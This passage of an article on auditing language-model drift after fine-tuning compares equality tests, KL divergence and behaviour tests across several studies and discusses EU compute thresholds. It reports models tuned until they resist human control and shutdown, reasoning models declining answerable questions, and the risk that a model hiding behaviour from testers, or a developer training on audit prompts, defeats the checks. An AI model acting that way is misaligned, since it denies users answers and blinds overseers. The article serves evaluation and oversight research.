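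The distance in this test is the largest difference in average φ that such a network can find. Since φ always lies between −½ and ½, the distance is less than the TV between the scores, which is at most the TV between the answers. An alarm at tolerance ε is therefore evidence that the probability of some event has changed by more than ε. As with any drift measured on labels, such a change can also occur without raising an alarm.

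Richter and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3-8B-Instruct after tuning it on five sets of ordinary language tasks. They set a strict tolerance, ε = 0.0038, by measuring how far the toxicity scores moved when they changed only the original model's sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test flagged all five tuned models every time. One of them was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less, although it was tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and rewrite sentences. When the tolerance was above a model's true distance, the test almost never flagged that model.

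The same test also raises alarms about improvements. In a translation audit comparing Llama-3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better, it raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 samples. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

An auditor with access to token probabilities can measure KL directly. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured reverse KL from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in nats per answer, for three small models that other developers had trained to reason step by step. The behaviour scores in the table are averages over several models of each type, so they correspond only loosely to the KL figures.

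| Reasoning training | KL on toxicity prompts | Toxicity (ordinary model: 17.7%) | KL on ethics questions | Ethics accuracy (ordinary model: 59.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 346 | 31.4% | 19 | 53.3% |
| Imitating a stronger model | 357 | 20.3% | 27 | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning | 474 | 41.9% | 410 | 25.7% |

Kini and colleagues conclude that larger drift tends to go with worse behaviour. The ethics columns fit this, but in the toxicity columns, a KL of 346 goes with a rise of 14 percentage points and a KL of 357 with a rise of only 3. An auditor who saw only the KL would find both values equally alarming. Part of each total may also reflect the length of reasoning models' answers.

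KL doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse. On questions about recent news, the model fine-tuned on worked reasoning had a KL of 294. Models of this type declined 77% of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 25% for the ordinary models. That is an improvement, because the answers weren't in their training data. But they also declined 74% of questions about earlier events, which they should have answered.

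*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example of drift without harm. Its method chooses training examples that improve a target skill while limiting forward KL on reference prompts that the developer wants to protect. The method predicts the KL from the Fisher information. Across budgets, the predicted and measured KL had a rank correlation of 0.97 in one experiment and 0.67 in another, so the method can control drift fairly well.

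But the effect of a looser budget on the protected behaviour depended on the task. In training on medical questions, a looser budget tended to go with worse results on tests of truthfulness and bias, with a rank correlation of 0.48. In training on emotional-support conversations, where the protected behaviour was school maths, a looser budget tended to go with better maths, with a correlation of 0.74. Maths accuracy rose by 8 percentage points in the main comparison for that task, so a strict alarm on KL would have discouraged a change that helped.

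### Has it changed for the worse?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures changes in chosen tendencies, such as whether a model accepts being shut down. Kaplan calibrates the test on unchanged models and on models with known changes before relying on it for others.

Two sets of 30 questions, each in six wordings, cover seeking power or resources and accepting human control. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

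The test asks each version every question twice to separate drift from noise. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so their spread shows how much apparent drift arises by chance. Across 40 versions and settings, the 95% interval for self-interest wrongly excluded zero twice, which is what chance predicts. Kaplan also uses the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. On self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models, not the labelling, so more questions would help more than a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

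An overall score would have missed the damage in a pilot study covering seven tendencies. Tuning on harmful advice lowered the overall share of aligned answers by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points.

The model's settings can hide drift too. Qwen can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same tuned weights with reasoning on and off. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to a copy tuned only on correct advice.

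| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model passes with reasoning on and fails badly with it off. Just 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an auditor who tests only the default setting could approve a model that behaves much worse in use.

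Kaplan also read the models' internal activations, which requires access to the weights. The reading for power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful content in the tuning data, even where the models' answers with reasoning on showed no effect. But tuning Qwen on correct advice alone moved its reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, and it didn't make Qwen's answers more self-interested. Like KL, the internal reading is much better at detecting change than at detecting harm.

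Comparing a model tuned on bad advice with a copy tuned on correct advice isolates the effect of the bad advice, but it leaves out any damage that tuning does by itself. In exploratory comparisons on harmful requests, the correct-advice copy of Llama had a refusal rate 19 percentage points lower than the original's, and Qwen's copy had a rate 31 points lower with reasoning off. An auditor who certified the original model should therefore also compare the new version with the original, to count those losses.

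Kaplan argues that the judge needn't be smarter than the model, because its biases cancel when it rates both versions. A constant bias does cancel, but a judge that misses some bad answers understates the change. The labelling model recognised only 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice. If it missed the same share of Qwen's harmful answers, the true harmful rate after fully harmful training would be about 70%, rather than the 54% it found.

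These results come from two small models that were deliberately made to drift. The questions look like a test, which didn't seem to affect the results, but a model that hides its behaviour from testers could defeat the method. The method is also impractical for detecting rare harms. Distinguishing a rate of one in a million from ten in a million would take about a million independent answers from each version, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

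### Which alarm is better, and who sets it?

Total drift is better for detecting tampering, while drift in a chosen behaviour is better for detecting harm. If a provider has announced an update, an equality test adds nothing, because the auditor already knows that the model has changed. Otherwise, the test takes little effort and can reveal an unannounced change. Detecting a change is a good reason to repeat the safety tests, but they shouldn't be skipped just because the equality test found no change.

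Total drift is a poor test for harm because it also rises in response to a JSON instruction, better translation or correct medical advice, and its size does little to distinguish these from real damage. A behaviour test has the serious weakness of missing anything its questions don't cover, but a failure is better evidence of harm than a large drift is. The auditor should assess each behaviour separately instead of averaging them, and use a stricter threshold for each, since 20 tests at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average if no behaviour had changed.

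Whoever picks the prompts can strongly influence the result. Kini and colleagues measured a GRPO model whose KL was 8.5 nats on news questions and 346 nats on toxicity prompts. With a limit of 10 nats, the model would pass an audit that used the news questions but exceed the limit by a factor of 35 on the toxicity prompts. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, the developer chooses the reference prompts, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete set may understate the drift.

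The thresholds are just as much a matter of choice, because none of them follows from the mathematics of a divergence. Gao and colleagues' test has a false-alarm rate but no tolerance for harmless drift. Richter and colleagues base their tolerance on a change they consider acceptable, such as new sampling settings. Jung and colleagues tune their drift budget on held-out data. Kaplan uses 5 percentage points as a reference for "no effect" but did not formally fix that figure before measuring.

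An independent auditor should choose the prompts, keep them private and fix the tolerance before seeing any results. A developer who knows the prompts can train on them, and one who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can pick a value the model already meets.

### What European rules measure instead

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this depends mainly on computing power. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

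WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the underlying question is whether there has been a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that compute is an indicative criterion for such a change. That question is closer to an auditor's. The law firm Freshfields notes that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

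The compute used to tune a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. If each example had 500 tokens, Kaplan's tuning of Qwen on harmful advice took roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the lower fallback threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as its provider. With reasoning off, the tuned model gave aligned answers to 45% of the self-interest questions, compared with 88% for the copy tuned on correct advice.

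The rule also applies only to downstream modifiers. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that further training by the original provider never creates a new model. Whether a given change to the weights counts as creating a new model can therefore depend on who makes it.

Compute still has advantages here. A company can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on prompts. The rule also determines who has legal duties, not whether a model is harmful, and the Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would fall below it. A limit on KL would track changes in the model more directly, but regulators would first have to specify the prompts, the direction of the KL and the sampling settings, and the KL still wouldn't distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one.
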